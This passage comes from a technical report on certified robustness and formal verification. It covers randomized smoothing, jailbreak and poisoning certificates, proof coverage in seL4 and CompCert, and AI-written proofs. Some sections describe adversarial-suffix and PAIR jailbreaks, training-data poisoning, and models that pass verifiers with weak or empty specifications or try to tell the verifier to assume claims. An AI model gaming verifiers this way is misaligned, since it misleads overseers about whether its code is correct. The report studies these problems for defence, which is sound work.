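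They also measured how long the proofs took. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the curve intact. They recommend designing training methods that make networks faster to verify, instead of raising time limits to collect a few more proofs. A sponsor should ask for the time limit alongside any certified accuracy, since a higher figure may only reflect more computing time.

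De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The "teacher" is an adversarially trained network, which is more accurate but hard to verify. The "student" is trained both to be provable and to reproduce the values in the teacher's next-to-last layer. De Palma reports significant improvements over the same methods without a teacher, and the students have much higher certified accuracy than the teachers. But he acknowledges that certified networks still lag behind adversarially trained ones in ordinary accuracy and in resistance to actual attacks.

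### Randomized smoothing

The other main approach leaves the network unchanged but changes how it is used. It works with any "base" classifier. To classify an image x, the "smoothed" classifier runs the base classifier on many copies of x, each with random noise added to every colour value, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier has an ℓ₂ certified radius that depends only on σ and how often the base classifier returns each answer.

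Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base classifier answers A for a share p of the noisy copies of an image x, where p is more than half. If an attacker moves x by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The smoothed classifier still answers A if the base classifier answers A on more than half of the moved cloud. The proof uses only the fact that the region where the base classifier answers A contained a share p of the original cloud, so it has to hold for the least favourable region with that property.

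Moving the cloud makes points ahead of it more likely and points behind it less likely, and the change depends only on how far ahead or behind a point lies. The least favourable region therefore has A as far behind as possible, on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, makes this step exact.) Only distance along the direction of the move now matters. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A to contain a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by d, so A's share becomes

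Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is more than half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A perturbation of that size could change a single colour value by 163 of its 255 steps. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it would change each by only 0.64/√150528, or about 0.42/255, which is less than half the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

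With more than two classes, the same formula works if B stands for all the other classes together. Knowing the runner-up's share, q, gives a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If the runner-up in the example gets only 2 per cent of the votes, R rises from 0.64 to 0.83. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. Beyond R, the answer changes for some base classifier with the same vote shares, so certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network.

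The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the classifier can be any size. Cohen and colleagues used the proof to certify a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified defence could handle full-size images.

| ℓ₂ radius | Same change spread over every value | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
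| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Each row uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves both 49 per cent at 0.5 and 12 per cent at 3.0. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 2/255 on images of this size would take an ℓ₂ radius of 3.04, where certified accuracy is at most about 12 per cent.

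These figures are historical. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that obtained larger radii by training the base classifier adversarially. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls smoothing the strongest certification method available at the time. Deterministic verifiers have also reached ImageNet-sized networks since 2019, as the VGGNet16 results in VNN-COMP show, though those results cover only 18 questions about one network.

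### The sampling limit

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the network classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 copies as A, the bound is about 0.897, and the reported radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64.

The estimate also limits how large the radius can be. Even if all n samples agree, p could be slightly below 1, and the highest lower bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 samples this is about 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.8σ. This maximum grows very slowly with more samples.

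| Samples, all agreeing | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

This gives a quick check on published figures. In the ImageNet table, the row for radius 2.0 has σ = 0.5, but 100,000 samples can certify at most 1.9 at that noise level. A radius of 2.0 is 4σ, which needs about 218,000 agreeing samples. The row may come from a larger run, but more likely its σ is wrong. If the correct value is 1.0, the ordinary accuracy in that row should be 44 per cent, not 57.

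Sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and they certified only 500 of the test images. With that sample size, a certified accuracy of 49 per cent has a margin of error of more than four points either way. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) also uses 500 test images for CIFAR-10. It reports the certified accuracy of the worst class as well as the average, which is useful because a good average can hide a class with hardly any certificates. However, each class has only 50 images, so one image shifts its class's score by two points.

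The guarantee is statistical. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so 10,000 of them could include about ten errors. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies that classifier but deploys the base network to save time has no guarantee.

In use, even the smoothed classifier has to rely on a finite number of votes, and Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 samples per image and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the true majority, but can bring the vote near 50 per cent and make the procedure abstain often. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an abstention.

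### High resolution, changed labels and large changes

R doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so a fixed ℓ₂ radius guarantees less per pixel as images grow. If all values change equally, the example's radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 3/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image, 0.42/255 at 224 × 224 and 0.09/255 at 1,024 × 1,024. A better calculation can't avoid this decline, because the bound is tight in every direction, including that one. The 2022 survey also cites several negative results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed classifiers.

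Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. A 224 × 224 image has 16 pixels for each pixel of a 56 × 56 version. Averaging each block of 16 reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large before the object becomes equally hard to recognise. R then grows by the same factor, which offsets the growth in √d, where d is the number of values. This answers the objection when the extra pixels are redundant, but not when the class depends on fine detail that the noise would erase, such as a hairline crack in a turbine blade.

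Robustness can also be the wrong requirement near a real boundary between classes. If two inputs with different correct answers are a distance D apart, no classifier can be right on both with certified radii above D/2, because the point halfway between them would need two answers. This hardly matters for everyday photographs at 8/255, since a person would still see the same object after a change that small. In ACAS Xu, though, a small difference in an intruder's position can correctly require a different advisory. Reluplex found an input near one of its test points, at δ = 0.05, for which the network gave a different advisory, and this might not be an error. In such a system, someone who knows the domain has to choose a radius for each input, and 100 per cent certified accuracy at a uniform radius would be a reason for suspicion.

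Most ways of changing a picture fall far outside any of these radii. A sticker over 1 per cent of a 224 × 224 image affects about 1,500 colour values and can produce an ℓ₂ change of almost 39, some 60 times the radius in the example. Rotating or cropping the picture can change nearly every value. The permitted set can be defined differently, as in the MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP, which covers the images a camera would take as it moves slightly. But the movements are only about 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, so the guarantees still cover tiny changes, though more meaningful ones.

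### Certificates for text

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, so researchers must decide what counts as a nearby sentence. In VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark, the developers took sentences such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human, generated variants with typing errors, changed words and rephrasings, and used a language model to convert each variant into a list of numbers. They drew the smallest box that contains those lists. A "verified" answer means a small classifier labels every point in the box correctly. It doesn't cover rephrasings whose numbers fall outside the box or verify the language model that produced the numbers.

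*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to a language model used as a classifier, for example to judge whether a review is positive. The attacker may only replace words with synonyms, which are drawn from the dictionary database WordNet and a measure of word similarity. The method first filters the input to keep its core meaning, then calculates the certified radius for the filtered text. Before relying on the result, a user would need to know whether an attacker's edits could change what the filter keeps.

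Other work deals with jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it should refuse. One kind adds a suffix of apparent nonsense, found by automated search, to a harmful request. SmoothLLM defends against these by making several copies of the prompt, replacing a share of the characters in each at random, and following the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a certificate for this defence, a lower limit on the probability that it succeeds. The certificate assumes that the prompt is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix are changed.

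The guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. For attacks on the older model Llama 2, the average prompt was 168 characters long, including a 95-character suffix. Replacing 10 per cent of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, 99 per cent of copies are harmless and a majority vote among 11 copies almost never fails. If it takes ten, only 39 per cent are harmless, and the vote succeeds about 22 per cent of the time. In that case, adding copies lowers the success rate. The number of changes needed, k, depends on the attacker's suffix, so the defender does not choose it.

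*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with an exponential curve fitted to the measured success rate of known attacks as more characters change, and derives the certificate from that curve. Attacks based on nonsense suffixes fail after a few changes. Attacks by PAIR, which uses another language model to write persuasive prompts in ordinary language, survive many more, so the same certified success probability requires changing more characters or using more copies. The certificate is useful for comparing defences, but it holds only for attacks that behave like the ones measured. It is closer to a forecast than to the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved, which holds against every attack within the distance, known or not.

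Certificates against poisoned training data rest on firmer assumptions. Suppose a developer divides the training data into 100 parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote on the next token (a word or piece of a word). One poisoned document affects only one model. If 70 models vote for the right token and 20 for the runner-up, an attacker has to corrupt at least 25 models to force a tie. If only two models vote for a particular harmful token, the attacker has to corrupt at least 34 to make it tie with the right one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) concentrates on guarantees against particular harmful tokens, because in ordinary prose many next words would be acceptable.

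Generated text complicates the vote because each token affects all those after it. A certificate for the tenth token that assumes the first nine are fixed is invalid if the attacker can change the third. A harmful detail may also span several tokens, as a quantity such as "2.2g" probably does. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* defines separate certificates for single tokens, sequences, phrases and conversations of several turns, though the sequence certificates make generation slower. These certificates limit what poisoned training data can make the ensemble write, but they don't cover malicious prompts.

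## Judging proof coverage in verified software

Programmers can state precisely what a sorting routine, a file-access check or an operating-system kernel must do, whereas nobody can yet write an exact specification for everything a chatbot should answer. AI models now write such programs and run on top of them. A proof that a kernel keeps programs out of one another's memory constrains any model running on that kernel, whatever the model attempts, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Provable-safety research therefore also counts proofs about ordinary code. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts from industry, government and civil society rank areas of AI security by importance. Secure code generation came fifth and formal verification of security properties ninth.

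### Several coverage figures for one module

Proof coverage is the share of a system that machine-checked proofs cover, and the figure depends on what is counted. For example, the programmers of a 100-function module may have written specifications for 40 functions and proved that 30 of those meet their specifications, but 10 of the 30 specifications may be trivially true, meaning that any code would satisfy them.

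| What the figure compares | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Proved functions with all functions | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Proved functions with those that have a specification | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| Functions with a proved, non-trivial specification with all functions | 20 / 100 | 20% |

The 75 per cent figure measures progress through a to-do list, and the team could raise it to 100 per cent by deleting the ten specifications it hasn't proved. Splitting one proved function into ten smaller ones, each with its own proof, would raise the 30 per cent figure to 36 per cent (39 out of 109) without making the program do anything new. Counting functions also ignores their length. If the 20 properly proved functions average 10 lines and the other 80 average 50, the proofs cover 200 of 4,200 lines, which is under 5 per cent.

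Some of the code in a proved function may be irrelevant to the proof. Suppose a function is meant to sort a list and report its length, but its specification mentions only the length. The verifier will accept the function even if it sorts incorrectly. Aaron Tomb and Rajeev Joshi proposed a measure called verification coverage, which counts a line as covered only if changing it could make the proof fail. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) refines this measure for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its tool separates code that the main specification depends on from code that matters only for side conditions, such as staying within array bounds.

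### Vacuous proofs and how to find them

A specification's precondition is its condition on the inputs, and its postcondition is its condition on the output. A proof is vacuous if no input meets the precondition, or if every output meets the postcondition. A contradictory precondition, such as "x is above 5 and below 3", makes any postcondition provable. Silva and colleagues show a method whose contradictory precondition allows a proof that 2 equals 3.

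Weak specifications are harder to spot than vacuous ones. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition requires only a result of at least 0. A function that always returns 0 meets this postcondition, even on the list 5, 3, 7. A proper specification requires that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. Without the first requirement, the specification would accept 100 for that list, and without the second, it would accept 3.

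A simple test for contradictory assumptions is to insert the statement "assert false" into the function and run the verifier again. If the verifier can prove the statement, the assumptions contradict each other or the program can never reach that line. Silva and colleagues note that this test produces many warnings. Finding one real input that meets every precondition shows that the preconditions are satisfiable.

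The more general test is to break the code on purpose and see whether the proof still passes. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that makes small changes to Dafny programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=" or deleting a statement. Each changed program is a "mutant", and a good specification should make the verifier reject it. In one example, a program returns the elements two arrays have in common, and its specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. Deleting the block that adds elements to the result makes the program always return an empty list, but the proof still passes. The specification can rule this out by also requiring every common element to appear in the result.

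Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. On average, a program's specifications caught 82 per cent of its mutants, excluding those that were invalid or timed out. A surviving mutant doesn't always indicate a weak specification, since some changes don't affect what a program does. The team examined 284 survivors in 24 files by hand and found that 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 pointed to a weak specification and 50 were unclear. The 77 came from five specifications in 1,205 lines of code, and each of the five lacked a necessary guarantee.

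Checking which code a proof depends on takes less human effort but finds fewer problems. Silva and colleagues compared ProofPulse with human judgments of specifications in 252 Dafny programs and reported 90 per cent precision and perfect recall in recognising strong postconditions. Recomputing the results for weak postconditions shows that the tool flagged only 13 of 34 in its better configuration. Its warnings were always right in this test, but the absence of a warning was poor evidence that a specification was strong.

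### What the seL4 and CompCert proofs cover

Two hand-verified systems show what a coverage figure leaves out even when the specifications are good. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that its C code does what an abstract specification of the kernel requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, a low-level language close to machine instructions. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) puts the effort at around 11 person-years and some 200,000 lines of script for the proof assistant Isabelle, more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), the team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 in testing and 144 during verification.

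The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the proof assumes correct management of the caches and the translation lookaside buffer, where a processor keeps recent memory-address translations. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. The 2015 survey calls the kernel, assembly included, "fully formally verified". By line count, however, the proofs cover 81 per cent of the kernel (7,500 of 9,300 lines) if the 8,700 lines of C include the boot code, and 83 per cent (8,700 of 10,500) if they don't.

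The figure also depends on how one builds the kernel. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, states that every C function in the verified build has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called. Code for other processor types lies outside that build, so if seL4 is compiled for an unsupported processor, part of its code has no proof.

The seL4 project later shrank the trusted base without proving any more of the C code. An automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C source, so users no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker. According to seL4's FAQ, this works only at moderate optimisation levels, and faults may remain in the cache handling, the assembly and the boot code. A count of proved C functions would not have shown this large improvement in the guarantee.

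CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in the proof assistant Coq, that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source program does. *QED at Large* (2020) reports that the original development had about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13 per cent were the compiler itself and the rest were mostly specification and proof. Csmith, a program that generates random C programs to test compilers, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both open-source compilers, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.

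Studies have found bugs in the unverified parts of the CompCert compiler. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what CompCert's users must trust, including Coq's logic, the formal definition of C, the front end that prepares ordinary C code, and the code that expands some pseudo-instructions into real ones. Recent bugs included a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed in the wrong order and a formal description of two pseudo-instructions that omitted that they overwrite temporary registers. A valid proof that relies on such a description can still be wrong about the machine. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found that most bugs were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions, and that none were in the verified parts.

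Verification has done less well in distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate. Amaral and colleagues cite a study by Pedro Fonseca and others that found 16 faults in three formally verified systems, some of them due to incorrect or incomplete specifications. In all these cases coverage was a good guide to where the bugs would not be but a poor guide to how many remained, which depended on what the uncovered part did. Leaving 20 per cent of a system's code unproved matters much more if that code manages memory than if it formats log messages.

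### AI-written proofs

Proving one small kernel correct took eleven person-years, which explains why few projects attempt such proofs. Language models might change that. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as generating verified code from a formal specification. The model has to write both the program and the proof. The benchmark, released in September 2025, has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean (a proof assistant popular with mathematicians). Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof work to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to construct the proof itself.

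On most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts, with the verifier's error messages as feedback. The headline success rates, which count a task as solved if any of the models solved it, are 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

| | Tasks scored | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
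| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The main results cover about 6,900 of the 12,504 tasks. Bursuc and colleagues removed specifications that failed quality checks, and they reported 4,006 Lean tasks from an older collection separately because those specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. Models solved 41.8 per cent of these older tasks, and including them would have raised the Lean result from 27 to about 36 per cent.

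Models could try to cheat, for instance by telling the verifier to assume that a claim is true. The benchmark's software rejects such answers and prevents models from changing the specification, but these checks don't help if the specification is too weak. In a manual check of five successful answers for each language and source, roughly 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. If 9 per cent of the successful Dafny answers also had weak specifications, the share of all Dafny tasks solved with adequate specifications would be about 75 per cent instead of 82.

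Bursuc and colleagues also reran DafnyBench, an older benchmark of 782 programs that already have code and specifications and lack only the hints the verifier needs. They describe the result as a rise from 68 to 96 per cent in just over a year, but the 68 per cent was the score of a single model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96 per cent combines several models. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89 per cent. That 21-point gain is still fast and removes about two-thirds of the failures, but it leaves little room for further improvement, as on the saturated VNN-COMP benchmarks.

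Most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Proofs about large systems are harder because each one depends on many earlier definitions and results. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that the best earlier result, achieved with the much older GPT-4, was 27 per cent of 340 selected seL4 theorems. That figure is unrelated to the 27 per cent for Lean.

### When the model writes the specification

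The vericoding benchmark supplies the specification, but many AI systems write their own. A model can then make its task easier, deliberately or not, by writing a weaker specification. Two studies from 2026 measure how often the verifier accepts work with an inadequate specification.

For *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,716 Verus programs that five models had written for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the programs they could assess. The team then checked the specifications in three ways. They used Verus to try to prove that the precondition was always false or the postcondition always true, and they tested each specification on concrete inputs with right and wrong outputs. They also used Verus to try to prove the specification equivalent to a reference written in advance.

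Only 42.3 per cent of the accepted programs passed all three checks. The failures are not equally strong evidence of a problem, because the checks differ in what they establish. About 24 per cent of the accepted programs had a failed test case or a provably trivial specification. Another 29 per cent failed only the comparison with the reference, meaning Verus did not find a proof of equivalence, though one may exist. The reference may also be defective. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36.

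Trivially true specifications were rare. The first check flagged 104 programs, or 1.5 per cent, while testing on concrete cases flagged 1,672. In the example module, then, searching for trivially true specifications would give a more accurate figure than counting proofs but would still miss most of the inadequate ones. The verifier's acceptance rate was also a poor way to compare models. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama's, but on the tasks both had attempted, its specifications were correct no more often.

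Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme gap with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. They reproduced a published method in which the model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. On HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted samples had no postcondition, so the verifier had shown only that the code was well formed and would terminate, not that its answers were right. The model was imitating the worked example in its instructions, which had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues emphasise a still lower figure, the 1.9 per cent of accepted samples whose postcondition refers to a definition in a separate specification file. The 5.3 per cent with any postcondition is a fairer basis for comparison, since a good postcondition does not need a separate definition.

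They also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On 687 programming-contest problems, with ten attempts each, the numbers fell at every stage.

| Stage | Samples left | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6,870 | 100% |
| Verifier accepted every component | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| Code also passed hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
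| Specification also passed its own checks | 535 | 7.8% |

So 15 per cent of the verified programs gave wrong answers in testing. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. The last row covers separate checks of the specification. One of them turns the postcondition into a small program, which should accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. More than half of the programs that were verified and passed their tests failed at this stage. Their code appeared correct, but the proof did not establish this, so a later change could break the code without breaking the proof.

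### Coverage when proofs are cheap

AI-written proofs are still expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) collects reported prices, which range from an average of $12.60 per problem for one system to $975 for another that works on research mathematics. At $12.60 each, the roughly 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals in seL4 would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. The original proof's 11 person-years fall within that range, at about $1.65 million if a person-year costs $150,000. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a goal in a kernel proof costs as much as a mathematics problem, and the $12.60 system solved only 54 per cent of one set of competition problems. It also leaves out the work of writing the kernel's specification.

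Proofs will probably become cheaper, which will make coverage a weaker measure of research progress. When proofs were expensive, high coverage implied that skilled people had spent years on the code and had thought about what it should do. A model can now produce high coverage without that work or thought. In the module of 100 functions, writing a trivially true specification for each of the 60 functions without one would raise the first count from 30 to 90 per cent in an afternoon but leave the stricter count at 20 per cent.

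A proof of a good specification rules out the same failures whether it took an hour or a year, and a team that lacked the resources to verify its access-control code may soon be able to do so. A sponsor who wants to protect a particular system can therefore still use proof coverage, provided that someone other than the prover writes or reviews the specifications.

That review still takes a lot of time. Amaral and colleagues needed eight hours to examine 284 surviving mutants, and their dataset contained 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions. At that speed, one person would need about 310 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, to review all the survivors for 43,178 lines of code whose proofs a computer can recheck automatically.

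## Checking that the proved property is the one safety needs

A reviewer of verified code asks whether the specification describes what the code should do. With a neural network, the reviewer also has to ask whether the proved property would prevent the accident that prompted the proof. Engineers call this validation. A verifier helps only with verification, which checks a system against its specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities, sums up validation as "did I build the right system?" and verification as "did I build the system right?"

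To validate a property, a reviewer can write down four statements:

1. the harm to prevent
2. a condition in the real world that would prevent it
3. a condition on the network's inputs and outputs that would bring about the real-world condition
4. the formula that the verifier receives

The reviewer then works upwards from the formula, checking at each step whether a statement could be true while the one above it is false. If so, either the formula must change or the proof rests on an unstated assumption, which should be added to the trusted base.

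### A car in a cross-wind

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give all four statements for a toy self-driving car. The harm is that the car leaves a straight road six metres wide, so the real-world condition is that it stays within three metres of the centre line. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways. A sensor measures the car's position, and a neural network reads the last two measurements and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

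The condition on the network applies when the current reading s and the previous reading r are both within 3.25 metres of the centre. The network's output u must then satisfy

|u + 2s − r| < 1.25.

The formula follows from simple arithmetic. If the car has just moved from position q to position p and nothing changes, it will move equally far again, to 2p − q. The network's adjustment adds u, and a shift in the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. The network receives the readings s and r instead of p and q, which adds an error of up to 0.5 for 2p and up to 0.25 for q. The next position therefore differs from u + 2s − r by at most 1.75. The formula keeps u + 2s − r within 1.25 of zero, so the car is at most 3 metres from the centre and still on the road. Its next reading is again within 3.25 metres, and the same argument covers the following step. Daggitt and colleagues checked this part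 of the proof with Agda, a proof assistant.

But the program rescales readings between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1 before the network receives them, so 3.25 becomes 0.90625. The verifier has to show that no inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 produce an output y for which 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y is at most 2.75 or at least 5.25. A reader can't recognise the road in these numbers, so a mistake in them would be easy to miss.

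Writing out the chain also shows how little margin for error it has. If the sensor can be off by 0.35 metres instead of 0.25, the bound rises to 3.3 metres and the guarantee fails. The model also treats the car as a point, so a real car could have two wheels on the verge while the proof still holds. For a car two metres wide, the real-world condition should require its centre to stay within two metres of the line.

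### The embedding gap

Proofs about the program around a network use meaningful quantities such as metres, while proofs about the network use lists of rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two the "embedding gap", after the embedding function that turns meaningful inputs into the network's numbers. Existing tools are poorly suited to this. Proof assistants can reason about ordinary programs, but Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest network verified entirely inside one has a few hundred neurons. Neural-network verifiers handle much larger networks but cannot reason about arbitrary code around them.

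People tend to write the same property several times, once for training the network, once for the verifier and once for the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree. Vehicle, a specification language developed by Daggitt and colleagues, lets the user write the property once, in physical units such as metres, and its compiler produces the three versions. An expert on cars can then check the specification without knowing anything about neural networks.

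Rescaling metres is easy because the formula is simple and every number between 0 and 1 corresponds to a position. Discrete inputs are harder. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no answer encoded as 1 or 0. An exact specification would have the verifier consider both cases, and 20 such answers would give about a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to allow every number between 0 and 1, including values like 0.5 that correspond to neither answer.

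The shortcut affects the two verdicts differently. If the region in the formula includes every real input but also some meaningless ones, a proof still covers every real input, but a counterexample may be one that could never occur. If the region leaves out some real inputs, a counterexample inside it can be genuine, but a proof doesn't cover the inputs left out. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the region is too large, too small or both.

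### Three benchmarks traced back to a hazard

The table applies the four statements to three VNN-COMP benchmarks.

| | ACAS Xu, property 3 | safeNLP | cersyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Two aircraft collide | A user believes that a chatbot is a person | A controlled machine breaks a safety limit |
| Real-world condition | The aircraft never come too close | The chatbot discloses that it is a machine whenever a user asks | The machine never leaves its permitted states |
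| Condition on the network | No "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, ahead and approaching | The classifier recognises the question, however the user words it | Every state marked safe is permitted and leads to another state marked safe |
| Formula | Ranges for five inputs; "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | Every point in a 30-dimensional box gets the "positive" label | Ranges for two to six state variables; two inequalities |

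For ACAS Xu, even the verbal description of the network's condition is broader than the formula. Cordeiro and colleagues paraphrase property 3 as a rule that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, but the formula covers only high speeds within a narrow band of distances.

Property 3 is even less closely linked to preventing collisions. When it applies, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. If a strong turn changes the heading by three degrees a second, the aircraft moves sideways by about 22 feet at most in that time, which would hardly prevent a collision between two aircraft at the same altitude. An advisory has to come earlier to prevent the collision, at distances that property 3 does not cover. The property is still worth checking because a violation would be alarming, but a proof of it is evidence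 only that the network lacks one glaring fault. Showing that the aircraft stay apart requires a proof about their motion over time, like the VerticalCAS proofs in ARCH-COMP.

The safeNLP boxes are both too small and too large. A new rephrasing of a question may fall outside its box. A 30-dimensional box also has about a billion corners, and most of the points inside it probably don't correspond to any sentence. The 662 counterexamples that the leading tools found in 2026 are lists of numbers, and a user can exploit one only by finding a sentence that the encoder turns into a list close to it.

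The benchmark also tests only whether the classifier misses positive sentences. All its boxes surround sentences that should be labelled positive, so a classifier that labelled everything positive would pass all 1,080 tests. A chatbot using that classifier would say it was a machine even when asked about the weather. Even a good classifier only recognises the question, and no formula in the benchmark checks that the chatbot then answers it truthfully.

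The property proved in the cersyve benchmark is much closer to the hazard it is meant to rule out. A safety certificate is a function that marks some of a machine's states as safe, and the verifier must prove two properties of it. Constraint satisfaction means every state marked safe is within the permitted limits. Forward invariance means the controller always takes the machine from a state marked safe to a state marked safe. By induction, a machine that starts in a state marked safe never breaks a limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the property has to hold everywhere in a bounded space of states, whereas most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods or part of the space.

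A simple certificate can show that a braking car will stop in time. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, a car travelling at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop, or 40 metres at 20 metres per second. A state counts as safe if the distance to the obstacle ahead is at least v²/10. Braking shortens the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a safe state leads to another safe state, and the car stops in time.

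The reviewer still has to check how many states the certificate marks as safe, because a certificate that marks none satisfies both conditions vacuously. The reviewer also has to check whether the equations of motion that cersyve's designers built into the network match the machine. On a wet road that reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so the proof for 40 metres does not show that it is safe.

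The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns stability. Its network combines a controller for a small drone with a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If V falls at every step from every state in a region where V is below some level c, the drone stays in the region and settles towards the state where V is lowest. Each of the 80 instances covers a random ring of states in which V lies between two values.

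In 2026 the two leading tools proved 68 rings and falsified 12, all for the same network. The proofs give a guarantee for a whole region only if the proved rings cover it without gaps. A falsified ring inside the region invalidates the argument, because the drone could pass through it. The model of the drone's motion is also approximate, since the designers trained a small ReLU network to imitate the equations so that verifiers could avoid trigonometric functions. If V falls by only 0.01 at some state and the imitation error can change V by 0.02, the proof for that state does not carry over to the original equations or to a real drone.

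### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

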